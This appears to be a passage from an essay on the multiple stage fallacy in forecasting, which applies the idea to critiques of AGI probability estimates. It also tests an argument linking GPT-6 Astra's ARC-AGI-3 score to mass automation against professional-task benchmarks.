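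Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably didn't properly condition his later probabilities on the earlier stages. To judge the fifth stage, Silver had to assume that Trump had already won the first four and was therefore a much stronger candidate than he had seemed. Forecasters can also treat an optional stage as necessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump already had enough delegates. Since people tend to choose moderate probabilities for each stage, adding stages can also push almost any combined probability towards zero.

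Estimating each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps can greatly change the answer. If five steps each have an 80% chance when considered separately, the chance that all five are true could be anything from 0% to 80%. It's 33% if the steps are independent, and 80% if they all depend on the same thing and so are either all true or all false. Alternative routes to the conclusion can raise its probability. If one route has a 33% chance of working and an independent route has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is 53%.

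Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never use the method. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) defends an estimate of the chance of reviving people frozen after death, which Yudkowsky had criticised. He says that his probabilities were conditional and that he had found no other route worth including. He adds that the method works fairly well for predicting what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. A business can measure each step among people who completed the previous one. Nobody has such data for the steps to AGI, so a product of guesses about them deserves much less trust.

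*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* makes an estimate of this kind, multiplying probabilities between 16% and 95% to get 0.4%. A commenter compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above its average. The answer is 50%, but requiring all five numbers to be above their own averages gives 3%. Similarly, better algorithms could make up for expensive computers. The forecasters replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. This addresses the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but not the complaint that some steps may be unnecessary. The commenter conceded that the forecasters' estimate of computing costs allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

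Forecasters can also inflate a probability by listing many alternative routes, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true chance for each route is 3%, that chance falls to 26%.

### From Astra's score to mass automation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, reports the score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same paragraph as a claim that the model handles "the most demanding professional work". The paragraph doesn't predict mass automation, but a reader could easily supply the missing steps. Astra solved almost every hidden game, so it can learn unfamiliar tasks. It can therefore do most of what professionals do at a computer, and by the end of 2031 firms will use AI in place of most of those professionals. That argument contains six joins:

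| Join | Status | Who could supply the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the 55 hidden games to new games of the same design | Supported, with OpenAI's memory features | ARC Prize could confirm it with new games |
| From games to unfamiliar tasks of other kinds | Unresolved | OpenAI and outside evaluators |
| From learning unfamiliar tasks to completing most professional projects | Defeated for Astra | Benchmark makers, for later models |
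| From completing projects to doing whole jobs | Unresolved | Employers |
| From doing whole jobs to replacing most of the people in them | Unresolved | Employers and statistical agencies |
| From Astra to the models of 2031 | Unresolved | AI companies and benchmark makers |

The step to new games holds only for the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning, since the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. The next step, to other kinds of task, involves a different population of tasks, since at work the goal may be unclear and the same action may not have the same effect twice.

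Some evidence favours the broad interpretation. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, the model built new tools for each game. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then one to fight guards, then one to predict where the patrols would move. An engineer might approach an unfamiliar problem in much the same way. But OpenAI would still have to say whether Astra had practised on similar games, and outside evaluators would have to test it on unrelated tasks.

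Benchmarks already test professional projects directly, so we can judge what Astra can do at work without the argument's links about games. Astra completed 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It also passed 42.6% of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Three models rank above it, but the leader passed only four more tasks, so the order means little. Astra's average score was 73.1%, so it often did much of a task correctly without passing.

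Both pass rates contradict the claim that Astra can complete most professional projects to the required standard. They don't show that it is bad at learning, because a project can fail for other reasons, such as a misread drawing. They also don't settle whether ARC-AGI-3 scores help predict success at work. Settling that would require testing many models on both kinds of task under comparable conditions.

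Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think even high scores would imply that AI can do entire digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Employers could test whether AI can do whole jobs by giving agents complete roles for several months and recording every time a person has to step in.

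Showing that AI can do a job wouldn't show that firms will remove the people who do it. So far, most workers use AI for only part of their work, and overall employment has barely changed. Employers know whether they are cutting posts because of AI or for another reason, and statistical agencies can combine their records with payroll data.

Extending the argument to 2031 shifts it from Astra today to later models. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is a good reason to expect those models to do much better than Astra. Rerunning older models under current conditions would show how much of that rise came from better harnesses and larger budgets.

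The argument from Astra's score therefore fails at the step from learning unfamiliar tasks to completing professional projects. Mass automation could still happen, because later models may succeed where Astra fails. A better argument for it would start from the rapid rise in completed freelance projects, leaving only the steps to whole jobs, to the replacement of workers and to future models. It would be a mistake to give each step a 50% chance just because it is unresolved, and then multiply those chances together. The steps also affect one another, since a model that could do whole jobs would give firms a much stronger reason to adopt it.

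No single organisation can check the whole argument. OpenAI knows how it trained each model and when it changes one, but it doesn't see most of the errors that reach an employer's clients. The employer sees those errors but may not know that the model behind its software has changed. Reynolds therefore wants developers to tell customers about changes, and customers to report failures. Some of the old evidence is still useful when a new model arrives. An employer could keep its test cases and marking rules, run the new version on them, and compare its errors with the old version's before letting it take over any more work.
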